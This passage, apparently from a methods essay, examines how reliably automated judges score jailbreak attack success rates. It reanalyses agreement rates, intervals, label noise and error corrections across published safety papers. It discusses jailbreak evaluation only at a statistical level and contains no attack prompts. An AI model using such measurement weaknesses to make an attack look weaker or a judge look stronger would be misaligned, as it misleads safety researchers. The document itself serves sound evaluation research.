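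*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the paper's two public test sets would support this claim on their own. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the counts by measuring pixels in a published figure, then repeated one of the tests with human labels from the paper's appendix.

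| Measure | Requests | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, by automated judge | 313 | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered | 250 | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests handled safely, by human label | 313 | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

By this test, o1's lead is significant on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, so the public data alone don't show that o1 is better on both. Beyer and colleagues stress that the original paper's findings remain sound because the paper also used larger internal test sets.

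Their test treats the two models' results as independent samples, although both models received the same requests. A paired test could give a different answer for the harmless requests, where o1 failed on 18 and Claude on 28. If both models failed on at least 13 of the same requests, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value below 0.05. If they shared no failures, it would be about 0.18. The totals therefore aren't enough to determine whether the difference was significant. On harmful requests, o1 did significantly better according to the automated judge, regardless of how many failures the models shared.

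The human labels are a bigger problem for the comparison because they reduce o1's lead on harmful requests from 8.6 points to 2. The judge had understated Claude's share of safe replies by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5, so the judge's errors account for about three quarters of the original lead. If people labelled all 313 replies from each model, as Beyer and colleagues assume, 2 points is about six requests. That difference would be significant under the exact test only if Claude had also failed on every request that o1 failed on.

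### What papers report about their judges

Recent papers vary in how many cases they label and in what they ask people to decide.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to build safety benchmarks. They had three experts label the last reply in each of 100 conversations, and their judge matched the majority label on 98.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in *DOUBTPROBE* and needed two judges, one to recognise harmful responses and one for needless refusals of harmless requests. Three experts labelled 50 responses for each type of attack and 400 responses to harmless requests. The paper doesn't give a total for the attack responses, which is 600 if two variants of one attack count as a single type and 650 if they count separately, as they do in the paper's results.

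In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge that splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. They compared it with human labels on 400 question-and-response pairs, using the categories failed, partially successful and successful.

The table adds Golchin and Wetter, whose experts also labelled whether the content would be practical to use, and three studies from earlier sections. The last column gives Wilson intervals calculated from the papers' agreement rates and case counts. The papers did not publish these intervals.

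| Study | Cases | Agreement | Calculated 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter, safety | 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| Golchin and Wetter, practicality | 100 | 94% | 87.5% to 97.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 98% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, attacks | 600 or 650 | 98.3% | 97.0% to 99.1% |
| Yin and colleagues, harmless requests | 400 | 89.6% | 86.2% to 92.2% |
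| Chu and colleagues, two categories | 400 | 98.5% | 96.8% to 99.3% |
| Chu and colleagues, three categories | 400 | 86.3% | 82.5% to 89.3% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93% | 88.6% to 95.8% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 | 92% | 85.0% to 95.9% |
| *Attention-Guided Reward* | 100 | 96% | 90.2% to 98.4% |

Five of these seven studies labelled fewer cases than the 300 in *JailbreakBench*, which came out in 2024.

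Golchin and Wetter deserve credit for publishing intervals, which Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues do not. Their bootstrap intervals are 83% to 95% for safety and 89% to 98% for practicality, and most of the limits are slightly higher than those from the Wilson method. They call these intervals narrow and conclude that the judge is reliable. But the safety interval allows for a judge that disagrees with the experts on 5% of responses or on 17%, more than three times as many.

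The headline result also depends on how often the judge and the experts agree that an attack succeeded, which the paper doesn't report. An attack counts as successful only if the response is both unsafe and practical, and the paper gives agreement on each label separately. The judge differed from the experts on safety in 10 cases and on practicality in 6. If these were 16 different cases and all of them changed the outcome, agreement on success would be 84%, with an interval of 76% to 90%. Agreement could also be well above 90%, since a disagreement about safety doesn't change the outcome when the judge and the experts both find the response impractical.

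In Chu and colleagues' study, the judge's agreement rate depended heavily on the choice of categories. With two categories, where partial and full successes both count as successes, the judge made 6 errors in 400 (98.5% agreement). With three categories, it made 55 (86.3%). The threshold between failure and partial success is the same in both versions, so 49 of the 55 errors were confusions between partial and full success. One of the paper's main findings is that full successes make up at most a quarter of the successes for every attack it re-evaluated. That finding depends on the distinction between partial and full success, where the judge made most of its errors, so the relevant agreement rate is 86.3%, not 98.5%.

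The paper also reports 97% accuracy on 200 responses for a version of the judge that checks facts. The Wilson interval is 93.6% to 98.6% if the responses are independent. But the set covers only 50 questions, with about four responses per question. If errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 responses would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 92% to 99%.

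Yin and colleagues used their labelled cases to choose among seven candidate judges. On the attack responses, GPT-4o scored highest with 98.3%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 97.5%. The difference is five cases whether the total was 600 or 650, too few to be significant in the exact test. On harmless requests, Claude led GPT-4o by less than half a point, or about two cases in 400. Both choices were reasonable, but the top judge's score is probably a little too high, because when scores are close, the highest is likely to be partly due to chance. Testing the chosen judge on a newly labelled sample would remove this bias.

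### One agreement rate for many models and attacks

Most of these samples mix responses from several models or attacks, and the papers then use the judge to compare those models or attacks. Golchin and Wetter drew their 100 responses from all ten models they studied and report a separate ASR for each model on each test set. If the sample was spread evenly, it contains about ten responses per model. If a judge agrees with the experts on nine of ten responses, the Wilson interval for its agreement rate is 60% to 98%.

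A sample of this size would probably not have revealed the problem that Beyer and colleagues found, where the judge's error was 11.1 points for Claude and 4.5 for o1. If all its errors were in the same direction, the judge would get about one of ten Claude responses wrong and most likely none of ten o1 responses. Yet an error of that size accounted for most of the difference between the models.

Zhang and colleagues' 100 conversations also include few for each pairing of attack method and model. Their conversation benchmark uses four attack methods, and the main experiments score ten models, so an even sample would contain two or three conversations per pairing.

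For single requests, the same paper uses a judge from an earlier study and cites the high agreement with humans reported there. It replaced the language model behind that judge with a newer version, so that the judge would not grade its own responses, and describes no new human check. The replacement avoids one source of bias, but the earlier agreement rate was measured with a different model on different responses. This is why Beyer and colleagues want a fresh check for each new attack or defence.

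Yin and colleagues sampled every attack type equally to address this problem. Even so, a judge that was right on all 50 responses of one type would have an interval of 93% to 100% for that type. Yin and colleagues report only the overall agreement rate of 98.3%, which corresponds to 10 or 11 errors. If ten errors fell on one attack type, the overall rate would be the same, but the judge's agreement on that type would be 80%, with an interval of 67% to 89%.

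Equal sampling also doesn't guarantee enough harmful responses of each type. The paper doesn't specify whether the labelled responses came from the undefended model or from defended ones. If they came from the undefended model, its published ASRs imply that about 160 of the 650 were harmful, and four of the thirteen types would account for more than 80% of those. The other nine types would have about 25 harmful responses in total, too few to estimate how often the judge misses harm in any one of them. Defended models would have produced even fewer harmful responses.

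One small table could list the number of errors for each model and attack. The individual rates would still be imprecise, but readers could see whether the errors were concentrated in one model or attack.

### Comparisons with human agreement

Papers often support a judge by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Golchin and Wetter report that their judge matched the experts' majority safety rating on 90% of responses, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. They conclude that the judge can stand in for expert evaluation.

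The 82% is reported without an interval. A simple one runs from about 76% to 88%, which overlaps the judge's interval of 83% to 95%. This overlap doesn't settle whether the two rates differ, just as it wouldn't for two judges tested on the same cases. A bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single person.

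A fairer comparison is between the judge's agreement with one expert and one expert's agreement with another. The published figures go some way towards this. When three people give one of two labels, either all three agree or the vote is two to one. In a unanimous case all three pairs agree, and in a split case only one pair does. If s is the share of split cases, the average agreement between pairs is

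1 − 2s/3

For this to equal 82%, s must be 27%, so the experts were unanimous on 73 responses and split on 27. On a split response, a judge agrees with two of the three experts if it sides with the majority and with one if it sides with the minority.

If all ten of the judge's errors were on split cases, its average agreement with a single expert was

(73 × 1 + 17 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3)/100 = 88%

If all ten were on unanimous cases, it was

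(63 × 1 + 27 × 2/3)/100 = 81%

So the judge may have agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, or slightly less. The next table applies the same calculation to the other studies that report both figures. The calculation for Yin and colleagues assumes that the published human agreement is an average over pairs of raters.

| Study | Two experts agree | Judge agrees with majority | Judge agrees with one expert |
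|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter, safety | 82% | 90% | 81% to 88% |
| Golchin and Wetter, practicality | 77% | 94% | 83% to 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Yin and colleagues, attacks | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% to 98.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, harmless requests | 90.4% | 89.6% | 85% to 92% |

The ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about where the errors fell and don't include sampling error. For practicality, the judge probably agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The difference is at least 5 percentage points, but in that least favourable case the margin of error is about 6 points. For safety, the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

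Zhang and colleagues report the judge's results on unanimous and split cases separately. The judge was right on all 91 unanimous cases and on 7 of the 9 split ones. Readers can see from this breakdown that its small advantage over a human expert depends entirely on nine responses. Other papers could easily report the same breakdown.

### When the labelled sample has a different mix

The agreement rate also depends strongly on which responses people label. A judge with the same two rates would have an agreement rate of 89% instead of 98% if the experts were split on half of the responses. The rate on split cases is very uncertain, since 7 of 9 has a Wilson interval of 45% to 94%.

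Some teams deliberately label more of the difficult cases, as in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* The raw agreement rate is then usually lower than the judge's agreement on the full set of responses.

The remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each kind of case and weight the results by how common each kind is in the full set. If kind h makes up a share W of all responses and the judge agrees with people on a share a of the n labelled cases of that kind, then

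agreement = Σ Wₕaₕ

SE² = Σ Wₕ² × aₕ(1 − aₕ)/nₕ

The correction can also lower the figure. In the sample from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the judge was right on 99 of the 100 flagged responses and 87 of the 100 passed ones, which gives the published 93%. If the judge again flags one response in ten overall, the weighted agreement is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.87, or 88%, with a simple interval of about 82% to 94%. The unweighted interval in the earlier table, 88.6% to 95.8%, doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

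The same applies to Yin and colleagues' equal samples of each attack type. Five of the thirteen types belong to one benchmark, which therefore supplies 38% of the labelled responses but counts for only 11% of the paper's main summary figure, an average over nine benchmarks. The weighted agreement would be 99.5% if all 11 of the judge's errors were on that benchmark and 97.6% if none were. The judge's rate of disagreement with people would be almost five times as high in the second case as in the first.

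Weighting requires knowing how the team selected the cases and how the judge performed on each kind, but papers often leave this information out. Weighting also can't make up for having very few labels in a category. If difficult responses make up 30% of the full set and the team labelled only nine of them, that small sample alone adds a margin of about 8 points to the overall agreement rate.

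## What larger human audits show that small samples miss

Most published checks spread a few hundred labels over many models and attacks, so they can't show whether a judge fails on a particular model or attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, used human labels for 6,642 responses. Four judges agreed with those labels only slightly more often than guessing would.

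### The audit

The researchers drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and sent them to four open-weight models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, both as plain requests and through four kinds of attack. People scored the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted responses scoring 3 or more as harmful. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges from 2024: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

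The paper's main comparison kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack, which left 2,746 responses. A judge that guesses at random would get about half of these right. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

A poorly chosen threshold doesn't explain this. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

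Combining the judges didn't help much either, because they tended to fail on the same responses. When three of the four judges were wrong, the fourth's accuracy fell well below its usual level, in one case to 17%.

With 2,746 independent cases, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% would be 1.9 percentage points. But the cases come from only 100 requests, about 27 per request. If a judge's errors within a request had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would carry about as much information as 750 independent cases, and the margin would be 3.6 points. It is therefore uncertain whether the judges do better than a coin flip, but their accuracy on these cases was far below 90%.

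The results for single pairings are much less certain. The smallest pairing had 105 labels before balancing, which gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points. If 22% of those responses were harmful, as in the full set, balancing would leave about 46 and widen the margin to 14 points.

The paper argues that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of model and attack. For example, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on Gemma-27B's. This 13-point gap is weak evidence. Pairings average 137 cases, and with that many in each, the gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers could also have picked many other gaps from the 80 accuracies (four judges on 20 pairings). The paper's remark that an AUROC of 0.48 is worse than guessing is also poorly supported, because with 137 cases the interval would run from about 0.38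 to 0.58, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The March 2026 preprint also contains two errors. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in the abstract but 6,442 in the introduction. The first figure matches ICML's listing and the sum of the two batches, 2,370 labels by the researchers and 4,272 by hired labellers. The preprint also swaps two percentages, giving 78% for the 1,437 harmful responses and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones. If counts fall from score 1 to score 5, as the paper reports, the three harmful scores could hold at most 60% of the responses, so the harmful share cannot be 78%.

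### Labelling only flagged responses

People labelled only responses that another judge, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged, so an accuracy of 50% is not as bad as it sounds.

The invented judge from the first worked example agreed with people on 90 of 100 cases. It flagged 42 responses, of which 36 were harmful and 6 were harmless. Suppose a team labels only those 42 and then balances the sample by keeping 6 harmful and 6 harmless responses. The judge's accuracy on this sample is 50% because it called all 12 harmful, and the same would be true of any judge scored on a balanced sample of its own flags, however good it was.

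None of the four audited judges was used to select the sample, but each would score close to 50% if it flagged nearly the same responses as StrongREJECT. A judge with 10% error rates whose mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's would still score about 90%. The audit therefore shows that these judges' verdicts give almost no information about whether a StrongREJECT flag is correct, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong about half of all responses.

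This is still a problem for jailbreak research, because the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the number of flagged responses. Only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged in the audit were harmful according to the human labels.

The audit also found that human ratings of harm didn't rise as the attacks went through more rounds of optimisation, which the paper presents as a sign that the attacks exploit weaknesses in judges. But according to its appendix, the filter probably removed many refusals from the early rounds, which would have made those rounds look more harmful than they were.

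A team can avoid some of these problems by also labelling responses that the judge did not flag. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a safeguard for AI agents, sampled equal numbers of attacks that its judges had labelled successful and unsuccessful. Agreement was 94% for one judge and 98% for another, and every error was a false alarm. Finding no missed attacks in a sample doesn't prove there are none, as the paper notes.

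### Why earlier checks found high agreement

*A Coin Flip for Safety* blames distribution shift, meaning that a judge has to label cases unlike those researchers validated it on. Attacks can produce garbled text, each model has its own style, and some topics are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for instance, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

Other studies also found that judges are sensitive to such changes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) made small changes to responses without altering their harmfulness, and one judge's false negative rate rose by as much as 24 percentage points. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all four. Rewording or reformatting an answer sometimes caused a judging error.

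Even rare judge errors add up when an attack makes many attempts, and one of the audited attacks makes up to 10,000 per request. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false alarms, even if no response is harmful. The usual validation sample is too small to detect an error rate that low. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm.

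But the audit has no unfiltered sample for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of new attacks and models from the effect of its filter. Responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama-3.1-8B, although no attack had distorted them, which suggests that the attacks aren't the main cause.

In September 2026, Mu found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 91%. Sampling error can't explain the gap between this result and an accuracy near 50%. The 400 responses included refusals, but removing them probably wouldn't explain the whole gap, because the classifier also ranked third of six judges on 330 responses with no refusals. Mu's samples also came from different models and attacks, and hadn't passed through the StrongREJECT filter.

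The audit also provides little evidence about newer judges, such as the GPT-5.1 judge that Golchin and Wetter used. None of the four judges in the audit is a recent general-purpose model.

### Noise in the human labels

Some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from mistakes by the people. Suppose a share e of the human labels is wrong, whatever the judge does. A judge with a true accuracy of a will then agree with the labels on a share

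a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 95% of them, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with 86%.

The evidence on label quality in *A Coin Flip for Safety* itself comes from a small sample. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 88% to 98%, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

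Balancing the sample makes this uncertainty matter more. The labelled set had more than three harmless responses for every harmful one, so even a low error rate puts many harmless responses in the harmful group. If 5% of labels were wrong in each direction, about 19% of the responses marked harmful would really be harmless, but only 1% of those marked harmless would be harmful. A balanced sample takes half its cases from each group, so about 10% of its labels would be wrong. The table repeats this calculation for the rest of the range, assuming the researchers' own labels were no better than the hired ones.

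| Wrong labels, full set | Wrong labels, balanced sample | Agreement of a perfect judge | Agreement of a judge that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 96% | 87% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 12% | 25% | 75% | 70% |

Even in the worst case, a good judge would score 70%, well above the 53% or 57% in the audit, so label noise could explain only part of the low scores.

Other teams' labels are noisy too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors separately labeled the same 1,200 responses, and their kappa on whether a response was a refusal was only 0.65. They resolved their disagreements by discussion before comparing the labels with the judge's.

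### Changing the judge but not the responses

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how an ASR changes when only the judge changes. They used Garak, an open-source tool that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports an ASR for each. Most of its built-in judges search for fixed words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 responses and had Grok-4.1 judge the same responses as Garak's judges.

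Grok and the built-in judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. The attack success rate can differ between judges by less than their disagreement rate, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues compared both with a third, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges agreed with it on 72% of responses and Grok on 89%, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. Much of the instability seems to come from crude pattern matching. Replacing one language model with another made less difference overall, with GPT-4o agreeing with the reference 85% of the time and Phi-4 82%. The difference could still be large in single categories, such as one attack where Phi-4 agreed with the reference 94% of the time and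 Grok only 75%.

According to the paper's abstract, ASRs can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. The appendix defines each range as the ASR plus or minus the rate at which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The ASR could shift that far only if every disagreement went the same way, so the actual shift will usually be smaller.

All these accuracies depend on GPT-5.2, which the team checked against 200 labels by the first author. It agreed with 93% of them, with a Wilson interval of 89% to 96%. But the 200 responses cover 25 categories, or about eight each, and ten of the 14 errors fell in three categories. In the Encoding category, GPT-5.2 produced four false positives, which would be half the labelled responses if the sample was spread evenly. The overall agreement rate is good evidence that GPT-5.2 is a reasonable reference on average, but it doesn't support the accuracies for individual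 categories.

### Comparing two attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In their example, a paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper scored its own method on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but scored the rival on a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 98% of requests would produce at least one harmful response in 392 tries. Because the two methods were scored differently, testing more requests would not make their rates comparable.

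The second condition is measurement validity: each ASR must accurately measure what it is supposed to. The choice of requests can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten of them about political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one of those ten cases. The original study had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a safety failure. More requests of the same kind would have narrowed the interval, but the ASR would still have been a poor measure of safety.

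Another threat is a judge whose errors differ between systems. If α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, the average measured ASR is

(share of harmful responses caught) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, attacks succeed equally often on two systems, and the judge is equally accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from the paper's numbers.

| | System A | System B |
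|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses caught | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Systems A and B are equally safe, but B looks 14 points less safe. With 100 requests per system, the margin of error on this gap is about 14 points, so a team might reasonably doubt it. With 10,000 requests, the margin is 1.4 points and the interval of 12.6 to 15.4 points excludes the true difference of zero, so the extra data makes the team more confident in a false conclusion.

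### Small samples or unsuitable ones

Beyer and colleagues name small datasets first among the sources of noise in safety research, followed by inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about bias. The two can be compared directly, because the typical total error of an estimate is

√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the cases in the sampled population but only 80% of the cases a team cares about. With 100 labels, the standard error is 3 points and the typical total error is 10.4. With 1,000 labels, the standard error falls below 1 point, but the total error only falls to 10.0 because the extra labels don't reduce the 10-point difference between the two populations.

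Bias also explains the gap between the small validations and the large audit better than chance does. If a judge's true accuracy were 57%, fewer than one in a billion random samples of 100 cases would show 90 or more agreements. The earlier checks must have measured something different, because of the judges, the models, the attacks or the way researchers chose the cases.

Small samples are still part of the problem, because they make bias hard to find. To find that a judge's false positive rate is 16% on one system and 30% on another, a team needs labeled responses from both. With 50 harmless responses from each, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the team could easily miss it.

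A few hundred well-chosen labels can be enough to rule out a large distortion. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), one person labeled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, with extra cases near the judge's threshold, where errors are most likely. Agreement was only 80%. After weighting the cases back to their real frequencies, the researchers estimated that human labels would raise the ASR by 7.2 points in one condition and lower it by 3.4 in another, without changing the order of the main results. With about 60 labels per condition, the sample can't rule out somewhat larger shifts, but it tests the paper's conclusions more directly than an overall agreement rate would.

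Chang and colleagues did a similar check with their 1,200 labels. They were testing whether models from the same pretraining run fail on the same jailbreaks more often than models from separate runs, and they worried that repeated judge errors might create a false similarity. The correlation between models was higher within a run than between runs, by 0.203 using the judge's labels and by 0.156 using human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The effect remained, but the interval is wide for so many labels because the responses answer only 100 prompts.

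## How judge error widens the uncertainty of attack success rates

A judge's error rates matter mainly because they affect the ASR. Suppose the hypothetical team has checked its judge on the 100 cases in the first worked example and now runs it on 1,000 new responses. The judge labels 300 of them harmful. Most papers would report an ASR of 30%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 33% if they gave one. That interval is calculated as if every verdict were correct, although the team's check found the judge wrong on 10 of the 100 cases.

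### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let FPR and FNR be the judge's false positive and false negative rates. The earlier formula for the average measured ASR is then

observed rate = (1 − FNR) × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Both of the team's error rates are 10%, so its corrected ASR is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80, or 25%.

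The raw attack success rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + FNR), where FPR and FNR are the judge's false positive and false negative rates, and too low when it is above that point. For the team's judge, that point is 50%. Since most attack attempts fail, a judge like this will usually overstate the success rate. It would flag about 10% of responses even if none were harmful. If it flags fewer than that, the corrected rate is negative, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero.

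### Where the uncertainty comes from

The correction uses three estimates, each with its own sampling error. Its approximate variance has one term for each:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + θ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged responses and θ is the corrected rate. The human-labelled sample has n₀ harmless cases and n₁ harmful ones. The weights (1 − θ)² and θ² are there because the false positive rate only affects harmless responses and the false negative rate only affects harmful ones. For the team, all figures except the case counts and variance shares are in percentage points:

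| Estimate | Cases behind it | Standard error | Change in corrected ASR per point | Resulting standard error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 18% |
| False positive rate | 60 | 3.9 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 71% |
| False negative rate | 40 | 4.7 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 12% |

The combined standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval for the corrected ASR runs from about 17% to 33%, three times as wide as the interval that ignores judge error.

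About 70% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which the team measured on 60 cases. Judging 100,000 responses instead of 1,000 would therefore only reduce the margin of error from 8.5 points to 7.7. Adding 60 more harmless cases with human labels would reduce it to 6.8.

Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmless and harmful cases. For this judge, the rule gives about 70 harmless and 30 harmful cases. That would reduce the margin only slightly, from 8.5 points with the team's 60/40 split to 8.2.

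The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it has the same weakness in small samples as the Wald interval. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version, which adds a few imaginary cases to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do for a single rate. For the team, this version gives an interval of about 15% to 33%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, using 200 labelled cases and 1,000 judged responses. The adjusted intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

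*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three variance terms to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. To claim at the 5% level that its ASR is below 30%, the team would need the judge to flag less than 28.4% of the 1,000 responses. The judge flagged 30%, so the data don't support the claim. If the team knew both error rates exactly, the threshold would be 31.5%, and the same data would support it. Feng and colleagues call this loss from estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

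Some studies count a request as a success when the judge flags any of several attempts. For these studies, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless responses as 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate and errors are assumed to be independent. With ten attempts per request, the team's judge would produce an ASR of 65% for an attack that never works. The Wilson interval for the judge's FPR is 5% to 20%, so this ASR could be anywhere from 38% to 89%. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, which would lower these ASRs. A team that reports success per request should check its judge on whole requests as well as on single responses.

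### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors on the new responses at the same rates as on the labelled ones. It doesn't require the share of harmful responses to be the same, and here that share is 40% in the labelled sample and an estimated 25% in the new one. But if the judge's false positive rate on the new responses were 20%, the corrected ASR would be 14%, and if it were 5%, the corrected ASR would be 29%. The interval of 17% to 33% doesn't account for a change in the false positive rate between the two samples.

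*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, although many of its comparisons were imprecise. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense text may draw more hallucinated replies, which commonly used judges tend to count as successes.

Unequal error rates can even reverse the order of two attacks, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out. In this invented case the judge raises more false alarms on attack B:

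| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 30% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Observed ASR | 30.5% | 33.8% |
| Corrected, assuming 10% error rates for both | 25.6% | 29.7% |

Applying the same correction to both attacks makes the comparison worse. The correction subtracts the same amount from each observed rate and divides both results by 0.8, which keeps their order and widens the gap between them. Here, B's false lead grows from about 3 points to about 4.

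*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem, partly in response to Lee and colleagues, whose assumption makes it tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Its main diagnostic is J, the denominator of the correction, which equals 1 minus the judge's false positive rate and false negative rate (1 − FPR − FNR). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates biases the comparison in proportion to 1/J, so the same mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weaker.

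Fiedler tested two judges on exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 for the other's, but 0.18 and 0.53 for their biology answers. In biology, where the judges' error rates differed between the models, one comparison that used the same error rates for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

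The remedy is to estimate J separately for each model. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, there is good reason not to share error rates between the models, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence for sharing them, since it may just be wide. Fiedler accepts that this check uses up part of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save.

### Multiplying by precision

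*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. If 75% of flagged responses are really harmful, an observed ASR of 30% becomes 22.5%. This correction needs human labels only for flagged responses, which are the only labels the audit had.

Correcting the ASR for precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. If the team's error rates hold for its 1,000 new responses, 250 of them are harmful and the judge flagged 225 of those. The precision-corrected ASR is therefore 22.5%, while the true ASR is 25%. The shortfall equals the false negative rate multiplied by the true ASR, so it is small when attacks rarely succeed or the judge rarely misses harmful responses. With a true ASR of 10%, the shortfall for this judge would be only one percentage point.

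Precision depends on the base rate, so a value measured on an earlier sample can be wrong for a new one. Using the 86% from the team's 100 cases gives a corrected ASR of 25.7%, which is close to the true ASR only because two errors offset each other. The 86% is too high for the new responses, and the method leaves out the harmful responses that the judge passed. Adding those back at the rate found in the old sample (4 of the 58 responses that the judge passed) gives 30.5%, which is further from the true ASR.

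### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error on a human-labelled subset and subtracts it from the judge's overall result. For an ASR it works like this:

- The team draws 100 of its 1,000 new responses at random and has people label them. Suppose they call 25 harmful, while the judge flags 30, with 8 false alarms and 3 misses.
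- It scores each labelled case as the judge's label minus the human one. A false alarm counts +1, a miss −1 and an agreement 0. The average is (8 − 3)/100, so on this subset the judge overstates the ASR by 5 points.
- The judge flags 270 of the other 900 responses, or 30%. Subtracting 5 points gives an ASR of 25%.

The variance is the sum of two parts, one for the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses and one for its average error on the labelled ones:

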